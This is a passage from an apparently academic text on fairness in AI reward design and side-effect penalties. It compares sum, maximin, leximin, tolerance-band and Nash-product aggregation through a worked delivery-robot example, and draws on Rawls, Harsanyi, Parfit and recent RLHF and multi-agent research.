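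Later work showed that adding is only part of the cause. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that pooled RLHF can fail to maximize even the average utility of its users. Suppose nine users prefer answer A by 0.1 and one prefers answer B by 1. The true sum favours B, by 1 to 0.9. If people choose according to the error model from the previous section with a reliability of 5, the nine pick A about 62 percent of the time and the tenth almost never does. The pooled choices favour A by 56 percent to 44, because the tenth user can do no more than pick B every time, however strong that user's preference is.

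Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by dividing the best attainable average utility by the average that a method achieves. With one comparison per user, the worst-case ratio for any method is at least roughly half the reliability parameter, even with unlimited data. For pooled RLHF, the worst-case ratio is at least about twice that bound, and it can grow exponentially when the model has to stay close to its original behaviour. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that, under their assumptions, pooling leaves people as well off on average as if the model answered each question by picking a rater at random and following that rater's choice.

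A designer who wants the sum therefore needs to know more than the raters' pooled choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) finds that the average reward across user types is the best target for a single model, but that learning it requires extra information about the raters.

A single reward model can serve some groups worse than others even when the groups are equal in size. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated three groups of 20 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. One shared reward model predicted 56.2 percent of the choices in the best-served group and 40.3 percent in the worst. Separate reward models narrowed the gap from 15.9 points to 9.6 and raised accuracy in all three groups. The paper attributes the gap to a dominant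 majority, but no group was larger than the others, so conflict between their tastes seems a likelier explanation. Separate reward models don't settle how to combine the groups' preferences when they must share one language model.

Some researchers now adjust the weights during training. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) bases each group's weight on how well the model has served that group so far. In tests with a small language model and survey data, this gave the highest fairness scores and competitive results for the worst-served group. *APPA* (2026) also assigns adaptive weights to all groups, and improves both the average and the worst group's result. Unlike fixed weights, adaptive weights can shift when a loss moves from one group to another. Deployed systems seem to have changed less. According to *What Do People Actually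 Want From AI?* (2026), RLHF still averages preferences into one reward model, and developers have not yet applied methods from social choice theory to widely available models.

### A good average beside a poor lowest entry

An average can be high even when a minority group fares badly or someone suffers a severe loss. In the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues with ten majority raters for each minority rater, accuracy weighted by group size would be about 69 percent, even though accuracy for the minority was 42 percent. Similarly, P1 has the highest average level of the four plans but also the lowest minimum.

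A designer who uses the sum should therefore look at the lowest level and the largest loss as well as the average, and check whether they belong to the same person each time. Using the sum does not always cause a low minimum, since Cleo would have only 20 points even if the robot did nothing. A low minimum is a warning sign when another available plan would raise it substantially while increasing the total loss only slightly. For example, P4 would give Cleo 7 more points than P1 and add only 3 to the summed loss.

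## Protecting the worst-off bystander: maximin and leximin

The sum rule leaves Cleo with 10 points. A designer who finds that unacceptable can use maximin, which makes the robot choose P3 and keeps her at 20. The moral support for maximin comes largely from Rawls's difference principle, under which a society may give some people better prospects than others only if lowering those prospects would leave the worst-off even worse off. For example, entrepreneurs may do better than unskilled workers if their higher rewards encourage innovation that raises the workers' prospects too.

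Rawls proposed giving priority to the worst-off as a principle for the basic institutions of a society. The principle compares the prospects of representative members of social groups, and it operates alongside principles that guarantee equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity. A side-effect penalty that takes the minimum over the residents of one building keeps only the priority for the worst-off.

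### Fixation on the lowest level

Under P3, Cleo has 3 more points than under P4 and Ben has 5 more, but Ana has 20 fewer. Neither Ben's gain nor Ana's loss affects the choice, because Cleo has the lowest level under both plans. Maximin would still favour P3 if it left Ana at 18, a loss of 32 points, since 18 is more than the 17 Cleo has under P4. It would also favour P3 if a hundred residents each lost 20 points. A maximin agent accepts any loss to other people for any gain to the worst-off person, as long as nobody falls below the old minimum. Siddique and colleagues similarly say that maximin often leads to inefficient solutions overall in multi-objective reinforcement learning.

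Rawls considers an extreme version of this objection. It seems extraordinary that the justice of giving better-off people another billion dollars should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replies that the difference principle is not meant for such abstract possibilities, because they cannot arise in a society whose institutions also satisfy his other principles.

He also describes two conditions under which the interests of different groups tend to move together:

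- Prospects are chain-connected if any advantage to the best-off that raises the lowest group also raises every group in between.
- Prospects are close-knit if nobody's can change without changing everyone else's.

Rawls thinks chain connection often holds in a just society, though his principle does not depend on either condition. The robot's plans violate both. Moving from P2 to P4 raises Ana and Cleo but lowers Ben, whose level is between theirs. Moving from P2 to P3 changes Ana's and Cleo's levels but leaves Ben at 45. A robot's options depend on corridors, lifts and parcels, and they can include a large loss for one person alongside a tiny gain for another, so Rawls's reply doesn't cover the robot.

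### A bystander the agent cannot help

Suppose now that the fourth resident, Dina, is seriously ill and has a level of 5 whatever the robot does.

| Plan | Levels (Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dina) | Lowest level | Second-lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 50, 50, 10, 5 | 5 | 10 |
| P2 | 45, 45, 16, 5 | 5 | 16 |
| P3 | 30, 45, 20, 5 | 5 | **20** |
| P4 | 50, 40, 17, 5 | 5 | 17 |

All four plans now tie under maximin because the bystanders' term F equals 5 under each, so the robot chooses by its own task reward. If P1 is one step shorter than the others, the robot follows P1. It would even follow a plan that brought everyone else down to 5 if that saved a step. The others lose their protection because the robot cannot affect the worst-off person, Dina, and a large building will often have someone like her.

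Applying the rule to losses avoids the problem in this case. Dina loses nothing under any plan, so minimizing the largest loss still picks P2. The problem returns if someone has a large loss under every plan, as Ana did when her heating failed and the robot measured losses from the initial state.

When values are negative, a bystander like Dina may give the agent a reason never to finish, because it receives F only on reaching a terminal state. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that their considerate agent can have this incentive. Suppose Dina's value is −500 in every terminal state, the agent loses one point per step, both caring coefficients are 1, and γ is 0.99. Finishing after ten steps gives a total of about −462, but wandering forever gives −100. Alamdari and colleagues proved that the best policy does finish under some conditions, so a designer who uses the worst-case version should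 check whether those conditions hold.

Leximin restores the ranking. The lowest levels tie at 5, so leximin compares the second-lowest levels and picks P3, as it did without Dina. Someone whose level is the same under two plans never affects how leximin ranks those plans, however low that level is.

Rawls also describes leximin, as a more general form of his principle, but expects that societies will rarely need it. He argues that if better-off people stand to gain a lot, there will surely be some way to improve the position of the worst-off too. A delivery robot cannot tax those gains to pay for Dina's care, as a government often can.

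Another remedy, from Alamdari and colleagues' *Policy Aggregation*, is to leave out anyone who is indifferent between all policies and apply range normalization to everyone else's returns. Leaving Dina out would restore the choice of P3 even without the normalization. But the rule excludes her only if she is indifferent between all the policies the robot could follow. If a single terrible policy would block her ambulance, she is still counted, even though the choice between the four plans makes no difference to her.

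Like maximin, leximin can put a tiny gain for the worst-off bystander ahead of a much larger loss to someone else. If P1 raised Dina from 5 to 5.1 points, leximin would pick P1, even though Cleo would have 10 points instead of 20.

### Levelling down

Because maximin ignores harm to anyone above the minimum, it also permits levelling down, in which better-off people lose and nobody gains. If a variant of P3 saved the robot a single step but lowered Ana and Ben to 20, leaving all three original residents at 20, the robot would choose it. Maximin never prefers levelling down for its own sake, since lowering people's levels cannot raise the lowest one.

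Leximin always ranks a levelled-down outcome, in which some people lose and nobody gains, below the original. It sorts the levels in each outcome from lowest to highest and compares the two lists at the first position where they differ. Levelling down cannot raise any position in the sorted list and must lower at least one, so the levelled-down outcome is worse at that first difference. Leximin therefore respects the Pareto principle, which says that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

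A penalty on the differences between people can violate this principle. Suppose the robot maximizes

average level − λ × (highest level − lowest level)

With three residents, taking one point from the best-off person lowers the average by a third of a point and can narrow the gap by one point. Any λ above 1/3 can therefore reward levelling down. Once λ exceeds about 0.53, the robot ranks leaving everyone at 20 above all four of its original plans. Some planning systems for automated vehicles include a similar equality term.

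Philosophers disagree about whether equality has any value apart from its benefits to people. The main argument that it does not is the "levelling-down objection", named by Derek Parfit. One version compares a world in which half the people are blind with one in which everyone is. If equality is good in itself, the second world is better in one respect, even though half the people are worse off and nobody is better off. Many people find that impossible to believe.

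Moderate egalitarians reply that they would never recommend blinding anyone, because they believe that levelling down improves an outcome in one respect but always makes it worse overall. The robot's score behaves similarly when λ is below 1/3. Parfit (2012) does not think this answers the objection. In his view, we should also reject theories that make implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better, even if their overall verdicts are acceptable.

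In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin defends equality by attacking an assumption behind the objection. This assumption, which he calls the Slogan, is that one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect if it is not better or worse for anyone. His main counterexample concerns justice in proportion to what people deserve. It seems bad if the worst murderers fare better than saints, though this may not be bad for any of them. Temkin thinks undeserved inequality is bad because it is unfair, and he accepts that levelling down removes some of that unfairness.

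Prioritarians give up the value of equality but still hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whatever anyone else has. Lowering Ana's level benefits nobody, so for a prioritarian it has nothing in its favour. Temkin replies that this is not a concern for equality, since it permits vast increases in inequality for a slight gain to the worse-off. He also uses Ingmar Persson's argument that prioritarians are themselves committed to impersonal values. A point is worth the same to Cleo as to Ana, so the extra importance prioritarians give to Cleo's point is not extra value for her. If that is right, prioritarians cannot consistently rely on the Slogan against egalitarians.

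For a side-effect penalty, the prioritarian position seems sufficient. The penalty exists to prevent harm, and there seems to be no reason to give a robot even partial credit for harming Ana when nobody benefits. A designer who wants an equality term can prevent levelling down by keeping that term's weight low enough that the whole score respects the Pareto principle.

### Computing leximin one level at a time

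Leximin is awkward to use with a standard learning algorithm. As Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023), in *Leximin Approximation*, explain, no function that turns a list of levels into one number can reproduce the leximin ranking in every problem. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, describe the usual alternative, which solves a sequence of problems:

1. Find the highest value that the lowest level can reach.
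2. Keep the lowest level at least that high, and find the highest value that the second-lowest can reach.
3. Continue up the list, keeping every level already settled at least as high as before.

With Dina in the building, the first step gives 5 and keeps all four plans, and the second gives 20 and keeps only P3. Maximin stops after the first step. Several training algorithms aim at maximin directly.

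Small errors in one step can have large effects later. Hartman and colleagues show this with a common variant that raises everyone together, fixes the levels of those who can go no higher, and continues with the rest. Suppose two people share one unit of something, so the best result is 0.5 each. If the software finds only 0.49 at the first step, each person could still reach 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49. Neither counts as having reached a limit, so no one's level is fixed and the procedure may never end.

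The step-by-step method above always ends, but Abernethy and colleagues prove that for some sets of options, even an arbitrarily small error can lead it far from the leximin result. This cannot happen if the attainable lists of levels form a convex polytope, a solid with flat sides like the one that represents policies in *Policy Aggregation*. The expected levels form such a polytope when a problem has finitely many states and actions and the robot may randomize. The guarantee may not extend to the policies that a particular neural network can represent.

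Abernethy and colleagues also study an approximation that does use one number. The agent minimizes

e^(−c·u₁) + e^(−c·u₂) + … + e^(−c·uₙ)

where a larger c puts more emphasis on low levels. Among the original four plans, the robot follows P1 when c is 0.01, P4 when c is 0.05 and P3 when c is 0.1. Dina adds the same amount to every plan's score, so she does not affect these choices. As c grows, the two lowest levels quickly approach their leximin values, but the others can lag behind for as long as one likes. The approximation therefore protects the bottom of the list better than the rest of it.

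### Near-ties and tolerance bands

Leximin compares the second-lowest levels only if the lowest are exactly equal, and learned values almost never are. Suppose one plan truly leads to levels of (50, 50, 20) for Ana, Ben and Cleo, and another to (21, 21, 20). Leximin should pick the first. But if the robot estimates Cleo's level as 19.99 under the first plan and 20.01 under the second, leximin picks the second, which leaves Ana and Ben each 29 points worse off. With learned values, leximin therefore behaves almost exactly like maximin, and tiny errors in the estimates of Dina's level again decide the outcome.

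A tolerance band treats levels as equal if they differ by no more than a set amount. Suppose the band is 3 points and the robot applies it at each step. The best lowest level is 20, so the robot keeps every plan whose lowest level is at least 17, which leaves P3 and P4. P4 has the higher second-lowest level, 40 against 30, so the robot follows P4. The band stops the robot from taking 20 points from Ana to give Cleo 3. With a band of 4 points, P2 also qualifies at the first step and wins at the second.

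Bands can make the choice inconsistent, however. If the robot compares the plans in pairs with a band of 3, the result is a cycle:

- P4 beats P3, because 17 and 20 count as equal and 40 is better than 30.
- P2 beats P4, because 16 and 17 count as equal and 45 is better than 40.
- P3 beats P2, because 20 and 16 are too far apart to count as equal.

Working through the list from the best available value avoids the cycle but makes the choice depend on plans the robot does not follow. If a locked door rules out P3, the best level available for the worst-off bystander drops to 17, which brings P2 within the band, and the robot switches from P4 to P2.

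Hartman and colleagues give a more careful definition. One plan beats another only if its level at some rank is higher by more than the tolerance and its levels at all lower ranks are at least as high. Under this definition, plans cannot beat one another in a cycle. With a tolerance of 3 points, P1 and P2 drop out and neither P3 nor P4 beats the other, so the designer can choose P4 by a second criterion, such as the smaller summed loss. The definition also allows for proportional errors. If the software finds at least 90 percent of the best value at each step, their algorithm approximates leximin to about 89 percent in this sense, however many people there are.

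The band should be at least as wide as the typical error in the estimates, or it will seldom have any effect. It should also be no wider than the loss the designer will let the worst-off person bear for others' sake, because the robot will sometimes impose that loss. If the typical error is larger than any loss Cleo should have to bear, no band meets both conditions, and the robot needs better estimates of her level.

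### Harsanyi's criticism and Rawls's reply

Harsanyi objects to the priority for the worst-off even when the levels are known exactly. In one of his examples, two patients have pneumonia, but there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live several months longer with the drug. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient because he is less fortunate, although it would do the other patient much more good.

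The result in this example depends on how one measures levels. If a level means the time a patient has left to live, whoever doesn't get the drug has almost none, so maximin ranks the two choices about equally and leximin favours giving it to the otherwise healthy patient. Another of Harsanyi's examples avoids this problem. A society can spend its surplus either on teaching advanced mathematics to someone with exceptional talent or on training a severely disabled person, who might learn to tie his shoelaces. The disabled person is worse off either way, so maximin and leximin both favour his small gain over the talented person's large one. The choice of P3 over P4 has the same structure.

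Rawls links his principle to Kant's demand that we treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi answers that denying someone resources to which he has no prior claim does not use him as a means. He adds that if it did, sacrificing one person's important need for another's trivial one would be an even worse violation. His answer is stronger in the robot's case, because P3 takes 20 points that Ana already had.

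Rawls responded to the examples in 1974 by saying that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant to tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi calls this defence inept, arguing that a country must also decide whether its scarce medical staff should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that this decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asks what number of people could mark the boundary between macro and micro principles.

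This defeats a restriction based on the number of people, but Rawls has a better reason for the restriction. He expects a just society's institutions to keep extreme trade-offs from arising, and neither a doctor with one dose nor a delivery robot has such institutions to rely on. A designer who applies maximin to a robot therefore cannot cite Rawls in support, even if Rawls was right about institutions.

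Maximin is still defensible in some cases. Rawls lists three features that make it a reasonable rule for choice under uncertainty: the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives could lead to outcomes one can hardly accept. The last two can also apply when comparing losses across people. If the robot's parcels might block fire exits, making sure every resident can get out matters most, and slightly widening the corridor for those who already can is worth little.

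Harsanyi would say that adding up well-measured welfare gives nearly the same answer in such cases. But he accepts maximin as an approximation for practical work such as setting tax rates, because it requires fewer detailed comparisons between people. The same advantage could justify maximin for a robot that can recognize a disaster but has only rough values for everything else.

### Tests for fixation

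A designer can look for fixation by removing the person with the lowest level from the list, retraining the agent and comparing its behaviour. With only Ana, Ben and Cleo in the building, removing Cleo switches a maximin robot from P3 to P1. The switch alone does not prove fixation, since any rule that gives Cleo weight may choose differently without her. The Nash product, for example, switches from P4 to P1. The designer should also compare that person's gain with the others' losses. Under P3, Cleo has 3 points more than under P4, while Ana and Ben together have 15 fewer, so they lose 5 points for each point she gains.

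If Dina is on the list, removing her instead makes the robot stop following its task reward alone and choose P3, which protects the others better. This result indicates that the agent cannot help the removed bystander.

Another useful test is to change the values of everyone except the worst-off bystander. Cutting all of Ana's levels by 30 percent leaves her with 21 points under P3, and the maximin robot still follows P3. If no moderate change to anyone else's values affects the agent's behaviour, the penalty is protecting only one person.

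The most direct test is to reduce the worst-off person's gain until the agent stops choosing the policy that provides it. The designer can lower Cleo's level under P3 from 20 towards the 17 she would have under P4, leaving everything else unchanged. With a tolerance band of 3 points, the robot already follows P4 when Cleo's level under P3 is 20. Under maximin or exact leximin, it still follows P3 when that level is 17.01, taking 20 points from Ana to give Cleo 0.01 points.

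## Multiplying welfare levels: the Nash product

A maximin robot takes 20 points from Ana for any gain to Cleo, while the sum rule puts the whole loss on Cleo. The Nash product avoids both results. Moving from P4 to P3 would multiply Cleo's level by about 1.18 and Ben's by 1.13, but Ana's by 0.6. The product would fall by a fifth, so a Nash robot stays with P4. It would switch to P1 only if that plan left Cleo with more than 13.6 points instead of 10.

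### From bargaining to social welfare

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain from an agreement but prefer different ones. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that his solution alone satisfies:

- Scale invariance: changing the units of one person's values does not change the agreement.
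- Pareto optimality: no other available agreement is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: two people in identical positions get the same.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an agreement that they would not have chosen does not change their choice.

To see why these conditions lead to the product, we can choose units so that the agreement with the largest product gives each person 1 point above the disagreement point. If people can agree on lotteries, no available agreement gives them a total above 2, because combining (1, 1) with a small chance of such an agreement would produce a larger product. If every division of 2 points were available, the two people would be in identical positions, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would select (1, 1). By the fourth condition, removing the divisions that aren't actually available leaves that choice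 unchanged.

In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura adapted Nash's solution to rank outcomes for a whole society. They measured each person's gain from a state that would be among the worst imaginable for everyone, rather than from the result of failed talks, and multiplied the gains together. Their version suits bystanders better because Ana, Ben and Cleo never negotiate with one another.

Because a logarithm turns a product into a sum and keeps the order of outcomes, maximizing the Nash product is the same as maximizing

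log(u₁ − d₁) + log(u₂ − d₂) + … + log(uₙ − dₙ)

Raising person i's welfare by one point adds about 1/(uᵢ − dᵢ) to this sum. If the disagreement point is zero, an extra point of welfare therefore counts 2.5 times as much for Cleo at 20 as for Ana at 50. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) note in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that the product rises whenever a better-off person gives something to a worse-off one, if the transfer is smaller than the gap between them. For a fixed total, equal gains give the largest product. Gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of 12. But a large enough total can make up for inequality. For example, gains of 2 and 9 have a product of 18.

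The sum and the product often agree. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, generated scenarios in which three equal groups would benefit from three proposals. When every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units, the two rules led to different choices in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios. When the benefits were random numbers from 1 to 101, they differed in about 17 percent. In one scenario where they differed, the first proposal saves one group $1 per medical visit and the other two $101 each, while the second saves every group $51. The first has the higher sum, 203 to 153, and the second has the higher product, 132,651 to 10,201.

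### Changing the units and moving the zero

The Nash product requires a zero point for each person's welfare, but not a common unit. The table shows the product of the residents' welfare levels under four treatments of Cleo's values.

| Change to Cleo's levels | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000 | 32,400 | 27,000 | **34,000** |
| Multiplied by 10 | 250,000 | 324,000 | 270,000 | **340,000** |
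| 100 added | **275,000** | 234,900 | 162,000 | 234,000 |
| 12 subtracted | below zero | 8,100 | **10,800** | 10,000 |

Multiplying Cleo's levels by ten still leaves P4 the winner, but adding 100 to them makes P1 the winner. Under P1 she now seems to fall from 120 to 110, a loss of 8 percent, instead of from 20 to 10, a loss of 50 percent. Adding any amount above 18 points causes the switch. Subtracting 12 has the opposite effect, because it puts her so close to zero that her small gains under P3 are proportionally large.

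Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe the same effect by saying that someone who stands to gain little from an agreement has more bargaining power. In a side-effect penalty, this power comes from the designer's choice of zero.

If Cleo's disagreement point shifts with her levels, the added constant cancels out. The safest way to ensure this is to define the disagreement point as a situation, such as being unable to leave her flat all day, and calculate its level with her own value function. A robot that learned her values in the wrong units and with an arbitrary constant would then still make the right choice, but it could choose wrongly if the disagreement point were a fixed number such as zero.

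Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, recommend Nash welfare for public resources when different people's urgency may not be comparable. Their main example is a highway fast lane. Drivers bid for it with tokens that they cannot buy or sell, and the system redistributes the winners' tokens at the end of each day. Under suitable conditions, the equilibrium maximizes Nash welfare over the long run. Having no access to the lane is a fairly natural zero for measuring its benefit, but harm has no such obvious zero.

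### Zero and the levels near it

If one person's level is zero, the product is zero whatever the others' levels are. A plan that leads to (50, 50, 0) therefore ties with one that leads to (0, 0, 0), and the robot has no reason to avoid ruining Ana and Ben once Cleo has nothing. One convention in fair division is to first keep as many people as possible above zero, then maximize the product for those people. This separates the two plans, but lifting one person slightly above zero still outweighs any loss to others that leaves them above zero.

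Dina, the seriously ill resident whose level is 5 whatever the robot does, is less of a problem for the Nash product than for maximin. Her level multiplies every plan's product by 5, so it doesn't affect the choice. But if her level were zero under every plan, all the products would be zero and the rule would no longer protect anyone else.

When a person's welfare is just above zero, very small changes in it have large effects on the product. Raising Cleo from 0.1 to 0.2 points doubles the product, which is enough to offset cutting Ana from 50 to 25. If the robot's estimates are accurate only to within half a point, an error could easily make Ana lose those 25 points.

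Negative welfare levels can reverse the ranking. In the doll experiment, every agent loses a point per step, so all the values are negative. Six agents with values of −7 have a product of 117,649, and six with values of −8 have a product of 262,144. An acting agent that maximized this product would try to make everyone's trip longer. With five agents, the product would be negative and shorter trips would rank higher, but the product would favour unequal trips over equal ones with the same total.

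Moore and colleagues avoid these problems by giving every group at least 1 unit under every proposal, because they say the product is degenerate below one. The problems actually begin at zero, since a level of 0.5 becomes 5 in units a tenth the size. But their minimum affects the results. If every group saved a further $50 in the example above, the product would also favour the first proposal, by 1,162,851 to 1,030,301.

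Multiplying users' expected welfare levels can favour a policy that always leaves someone with nothing. Fan and colleagues compare two policies for two users. The first gives 1 point to one user, chosen with equal probability, and nothing to the other, while the second gives each user slightly less than 0.5 for certain. Each user expects 0.5 under the first policy, so its product of expected levels is slightly higher, even though its product of actual levels is always zero. Fan and colleagues therefore compute the Nash welfare of each possible outcome and then average, which favours the second policy but makes the best policy computationally hard to find.

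### Why losses cannot simply be multiplied

A side-effect penalty usually compares the robot's plans with doing nothing. If doing nothing is also the disagreement point, none of the four plans gives anyone a gain for Nash's formula to multiply. The "gains" under P2 are −5, −5 and −4. Their product is −100, but with only Ana and Ben it would be +25.

Multiplying the losses does not help:

- P1: 0 × 0 × 10 = 0
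- P2: 5 × 5 × 4 = 100
- P3: 20 × 5 × 0 = 0
- P4: 0 × 10 × 3 = 0

A robot that minimized this product would treat P1, P3 and P4 as equally harmless because each leaves someone with no loss, which makes the product zero. It could take everything from Ben and Cleo as long as Ana lost nothing. Even when everyone loses something, concentrated losses tend to give the smallest product. Losses of 12, 1 and 1 have the same total as those under P2, but their product is only 12. A robot that maximized the product would choose P2, but it would rank taking 10 points from each resident even higher.

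Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017), in *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, found a similar asymmetry between dividing goods and chores. In competitive division, everyone receives the same budget of imaginary money, and prices adjust until people's preferred purchases exactly use up the items. With chores, everyone must instead earn the same amount by taking on work. In either case, nobody prefers another person's share. For goods, under a broad class of preferences, the method produces a single set of welfare levels, the one that maximizes the Nash product.

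When everyone must end up worse off, the competitive divisions are critical points of the product of losses, such as local maxima or minima, among the efficient divisions. Suppose two people share three chores. The first chore costs one person 1 point and the other 2, the second costs them 3 and 1, and the third costs each of them 1. Bogomolnaia and colleagues find four competitive divisions:

| Loss to first person | Loss to second person | Product of losses |
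|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

None of the competitive divisions has the smallest possible product of losses, which is zero and comes from giving one person all the work. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest picking the competitive division with the largest product, which here gives each person a loss of 1.5. This is safe only because they have already excluded inefficient divisions, which could raise the product by wasting people's effort.

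The number of competitive divisions can grow exponentially with the numbers of people and chores. With three or more people, any rule that always picks one efficient, envy-free division of chores must sometimes jump suddenly, so a slight change in someone's values may completely change who does what. *Dividing Bads is Harder than Dividing Goods* (2020) adds that finding a competitive division of chores is computationally hard even under conditions that guarantee one exists.

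Chores can be treated as goods by dividing up exemptions from them, but each person can use only a limited amount of exemption. If three people share one chore, there are two units of exemption to hand out, and nobody can use more than one. Ordinary goods have no such limit, and Bogomolnaia and colleagues trace the difference between goods and burdens to this limit.

Their theorems concern items that people can divide into shares, so they do not determine which of the robot's four fixed plans is best. If the robot could do nothing, their method would lead to that choice, because no plan leaves anyone better off than the baseline. But the robot has parcels to deliver, so some loss is unavoidable.

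### Three places for the disagreement point

To apply the Nash product to harm, the designer has to set the disagreement point below the baseline, so that an acceptable plan counts as a gain for everyone. The designer can measure each person's welfare from a fixed zero, measure it from the worst that could happen to that person, or add a constant offset to everyone's change from the baseline. An offset of 21 puts each person's disagreement point 21 points below their baseline.

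| Method | Disagreement point (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels above zero | 0, 0, 0 | 25,000 | 32,400 | 27,000 | **34,000** |
| Worst level under any of the four plans | 30, 40, 10 | 0 | **450** | 0 | 0 |
| Change from baseline, plus 21 | 29, 29, −1 | **4,851** | 4,352 | 336 | 4,158 |

With the worst-case disagreement point, P2 wins because it is the only plan that is not the worst for anyone. This is a weak reason to choose it and depends on which plans are on the list. If the designer adds the useless plan from the discussion of normalization, which leads to (0, 40, 10), Ana's worst level drops from 30 to 0. P3 then has a product of 1,500 and P2 has 1,350, so the robot switches to P3.

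Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst case only over Pareto-optimal options. This restriction removes the useless plan, because P1 is better for Ana and Ben and equally good for Cleo. It does not remove a plan that leads to (60, 50, 0), because that plan is the best available for Ana. With that plan included, Cleo's worst level is 0 and the robot switches from P2 to P1.

They also consider a random dictator, a lottery in which each party has some chance of getting its favourite option. Suppose each resident has a one-in-three chance, and Ana, who likes P1 and P4 equally, would choose P1. The expected levels are then 43.3, 48.3 and 13.3. No single plan leaves all three residents above these levels, so again there are no plans to compare by their products unless the robot may mix plans.

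An offset has to exceed the largest loss the designer wants to consider, and its size affects the choice. With an offset of 12, Ana falls below zero under P3, and P2 has the largest product among the remaining plans. With an offset of 21, the robot follows P1. As the offset grows, everyone's proportional changes become small and the product ranks plans almost exactly as the sum does. Using the same offset for everyone also removes the effect of Cleo's lower starting level, since at the baseline all three residents are equally far from their disagreement points.

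The offset also removes the product's main advantage, because it is measured in the same units as the losses. If Cleo's values are ten times too large and the offset stays at 21, her losses of 100, 40 and 30 under P1, P2 and P4 put her welfare level below zero, so only P3 remains.

Measuring each person's welfare from a fixed zero seems the best of these options for a side-effect penalty. Making more plans available does not move the zero, and Cleo's low starting level still counts. The designer has to justify each person's zero and set it below any level the robot might ordinarily cause. A separate constraint can rule out plans that take someone to zero or below, where the product no longer distinguishes bad outcomes from worse ones.

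### An offset in a multi-agent experiment

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use offsets to score groups of agents that learn side by side. If Rᵢ is agent i's average return and there are N agents, their measure is

Nash welfare = exp[(1/N)·Σ log(1 + max(0, Rᵢ + c))] − 1

The offset c is 5 in the game Escape Room and 0 in the other two games. The agents do not train on this number. The researchers use it to choose settings and compare results.

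In Escape Room, three of five agents must each lose a point to pull a lever before the other two can leave and collect 10 points each. The best possible total is 17, but the three agents at the lever each end up with −1. With the offset, the values inside the logarithm are 5 for each agent at the lever and 16 for each agent that leaves, which gives a Nash welfare of 6.96, compared with 5 if nobody does anything. When Mohamed and colleagues added a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes, the agents shared the lever work. The total fell to 13.08, but Nash welfare rose to 7.50 and even the worst-off agent gained 1.27 points on average.

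That ranking depends on the offset c. If c were 20 instead of 5, the group with fixed roles would score 22.8, while the other group would score at most 22.6, even if it divided its points equally.

The contrast is larger in Clean Up, where agents eat apples but someone has to clean a river without reward to keep the apples growing. One group of five agents harvested 1,405 apples and had a Nash welfare of 65. Another group harvested 1,353 but divided them almost equally, and had a Nash welfare of 270. The poorest agent averaged 5 apples in the first group and 252 in the second. Agents in the first group could observe one another's rewards. Agents in the second disliked inequality and estimated how others were doing from a model of their own rewards.

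Although c is 0 in Clean Up, the 1 inside the logarithm also acts as a small offset. A third group harvested 1,530 apples while its poorest agent got none. A plain geometric mean would be zero, but the measure gives 70, which is higher than the score of the group whose poorest agent had 5. The added 1 keeps the score usable when an agent gets nothing, but it also makes the score depend on the unit. If the researchers counted apples by the hundred, the 1 would represent a hundred apples.

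Agents can achieve high Nash welfare without caring about each other. In the third game, where overeating destroys the supply of apples, a comparison agent that ignored everyone else achieved the highest Nash welfare. Some other settings scored well by keeping the harvest low and equal, which Mohamed and colleagues call the metric's failure mode. They therefore report the total and the lowest return alongside Nash welfare.

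### Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's criticism

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt study someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as bargainers and weight each by the probability p that it is correct:

p₁·log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂·log(u₂ − d₂) + …

They tentatively conclude that this approach is worse than at least one way of maximizing expected value, which corresponds to a weighted sum. In a later version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they find neither approach clearly better. A person can have a claim against being sacrificed that a theory lacks, but several of their objections concern the formula itself.

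With two options and a worst-case disagreement point, the split of time that maximizes the Nash product does not depend on how much each person has at stake. Suppose only Ana and Cleo count, with equal weights, and the robot can follow P3 or P4 or alternate between them. If it follows P4 for a share λ of the time, Ana gains 20λ above her worst level and Cleo gains 3(1 − λ). The product, 60λ(1 − λ), is largest when λ is one half. The robot therefore gives each plan half its time, though Ana has 20 points at stake and Cleo has 3.

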